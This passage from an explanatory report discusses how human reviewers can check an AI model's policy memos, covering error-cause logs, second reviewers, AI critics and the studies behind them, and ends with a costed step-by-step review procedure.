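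Accountability mainly affects effort, so it can't help much if reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise an error. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who were paid a bonus for accuracy still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

### A log of causes

A log of causes is meant to stop reviewers from explaining errors away. Before reviewers attribute an error to the brief or to chance, they write down what they would expect to see if that were the cause and what result would count against it. They then rerun the task and record what happened. Until then, the error counts in full against the system. This procedure is based on an inference from attribution research. It is not an established method, and its effect is not known.

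Suppose a model's policy memo applies last year's income limit for a housing benefit, and the reviewer suspects that the brief was unclear about the year. The reviewer writes down a prediction that the model should use the right limit in at least four of five new sessions with a corrected brief, and should usually fail in five sessions with the old one. If the brief was the only problem and the model succeeds 90% of the time with the corrected version, the chance of four or more successes is 92%. If the model lacks the skill and succeeds only 20% of the time, that chance is less than 1%. The reviewer also needs the sessions with the old brief because a model that had merely slipped by chance would succeed with either version.

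Writing the prediction first makes it harder to reinterpret the result. Without a written prediction, a reviewer who sees three successes out of five might either call the explanation confirmed or decide that the new brief was still unclear. The person who judges the new memos should not know which brief produced them.

The log becomes more useful as entries accumulate. If reviewers have blamed the brief for 20 errors and tests supported them in 6, a reviewer can reasonably give the next such excuse about a 30% chance of being right. The team may also find in the log that most of the faulty briefs came from one department, a problem it can correct.

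Most of the work is reading the new answers. A model may finish ten reruns in a few minutes, but someone has to judge ten memos. A team might therefore test only serious errors and a random sample of the rest. The log fails if reviewers fill in the form after deciding the cause, or write predictions so vague that any result would fit.

Recording errors might also change how reviewers feel about the system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review a simulated system that marked faces in photographs and was right 80% of the time. Some participants only said whether each result was correct, while others also corrected the mistakes by hand. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when answers were objectively right or wrong, but the detailed results are weaker. Trust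 did not differ significantly between the groups, and Honeycutt and colleagues did not count the difference in perceived accuracy as significant either (p = 0.050).

People who made corrections thought the system had changed more for the worse, although its accuracy had stayed the same. But two of the four groups came from the same team's earlier study, which had found lower trust, so the new experiment does not test that finding independently. In two further experiments on classifying text, with 144 and 94 people, the type of feedback did not significantly affect trust or perceived accuracy. None of the participants had to explain an error or test its cause, so the results are only a rough guide to the effects of keeping an error log.

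### Second reviewers and AI critics

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed, but helps less if both tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Now suppose that half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that each reviewer misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Each still misses 30% overall, but the second reviewer catches only half of the subtle errors that the first missed. If their misses are independent within each kind, together they miss 1% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones, or 13% of the total.

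Research on visual search suggests that two people often miss the same target. Chen and Howe describe work by Wolfe and colleagues in which one searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the other. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, and another in which it did not. Reviewers' misses will overlap even more if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or if both admire the system for the same reason. A team can reduce the overlap by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer and giving each reviewer a different job, such as tracing the sources or rebuilding the calculations.

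The second reviewer may also be an AI critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's work. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. When the code contained ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. Current models are much stronger, but a critic may still share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

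In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether human judgement adds anything to that of a stronger AI system. They collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them separately. A computer rule then chose the human or the AI answer to each question, based on how confident each had been. The main comparison used 952 of the questions.

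| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best combination | 69.3% |

The combination gained only 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule could have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual rule found few of these questions because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

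Xu and colleagues also took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. In another version, people answered smaller parts of each question. This helped with some long documents and factual searches but failed completely on deception, because the AI had divided up the topic of a conversation and left out whether someone was being deceptive.

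The participants were not experts, GPT-5-mini is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and the study was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. A more useful finding for supervisors may be that people and the AI noticed different things. In one set of conversations, people were better at spotting attempts at manipulation and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. This suggests assigning reviewers by the kind of error they are good at finding instead of waiting for the AI to report doubt.

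Seeded errors can show how much a particular critic adds to a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors and the critic catches 14. If their misses were independent, they would catch about 88% together. But if the critic catches only 3 of the 8 errors that the reviewer missed, the pair catches 15, or 75%. Whether the critic is worth its cost should depend on the share of the reviewer's misses that it catches, which here is 3 of 8.

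### A procedure for a model strong in mathematics and untested in policy analysis

Suppose a government department has had excellent results using a model for mathematical work and now wants it to write policy memos. The department could combine procedures that test reviewers and record errors with those that change what reviewers see.

| Step | Direct evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| 1. Divide the memos into kinds of task, such as summarising a law, estimating costs and recommending a policy. Start an empty reliability record for each and leave the mathematical record out. | Limited. Most people learned to divide work correctly when they saw results for two labelled sets of problems. |
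| 2. Have policy experts check a random sample of each kind and save the errors they find. | Sampling theory supports the estimate of the error rate, if the experts catch the errors. |
| 3. Train reviewers on some of those errors mixed with good memos, and keep one kind of error back as a test. | Yes, from one experiment with 24 people. It may not help with new kinds of error. |
| 4. Before reviewers open a memo, have them write a short answer to its main question. | Yes, for following wrong advice less often. It can lower accuracy when the AI is right. |
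| 5. Seed the memos with saved errors, give feedback on each seed and calculate a detection rate for each kind of task. | Yes, in visual search, for targets that resemble the seeds. For policy memos, it is an inference. |
| 6. Ask reviewers to justify a random sample of decisions, and do not reward speed. | Mixed. It helped students but not pilots. |
| 7. Give some memos to a second reviewer or an AI critic without showing the first verdict. | Mixed, and it depends on whether both miss the same errors. |
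| 8. Log the suspected cause of each serious error, with a prediction, and rerun the task. | None for the log itself. It is an inference from attribution research. |
| 9. Relax checking only where the error rate is low enough for the harm involved, and tighten it again when the model changes. | Statistics can supply the threshold, but it does not show how reviewers will behave afterwards. |

These procedures add considerable work. If the department reviews 100 memos a month at an hour each, 20 seeded memos add 20 hours and a second review of every fourth memo adds 25. Testing the causes of five errors, with ten reruns each and ten minutes to judge each result, adds about 8 more. The total is about 53 hours on top of the original 100, not counting training or expert sampling.

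The department could save some of that time by checking the mathematics automatically. If it can do only part of the procedure, it should start with the expert sample and the seeds. The sample shows how often the model is wrong about policy, and the seeds give an estimate of how many of its errors the reviewers miss. With both figures, the team can add the other steps one at a time and see whether each reduces the number of errors that get through.
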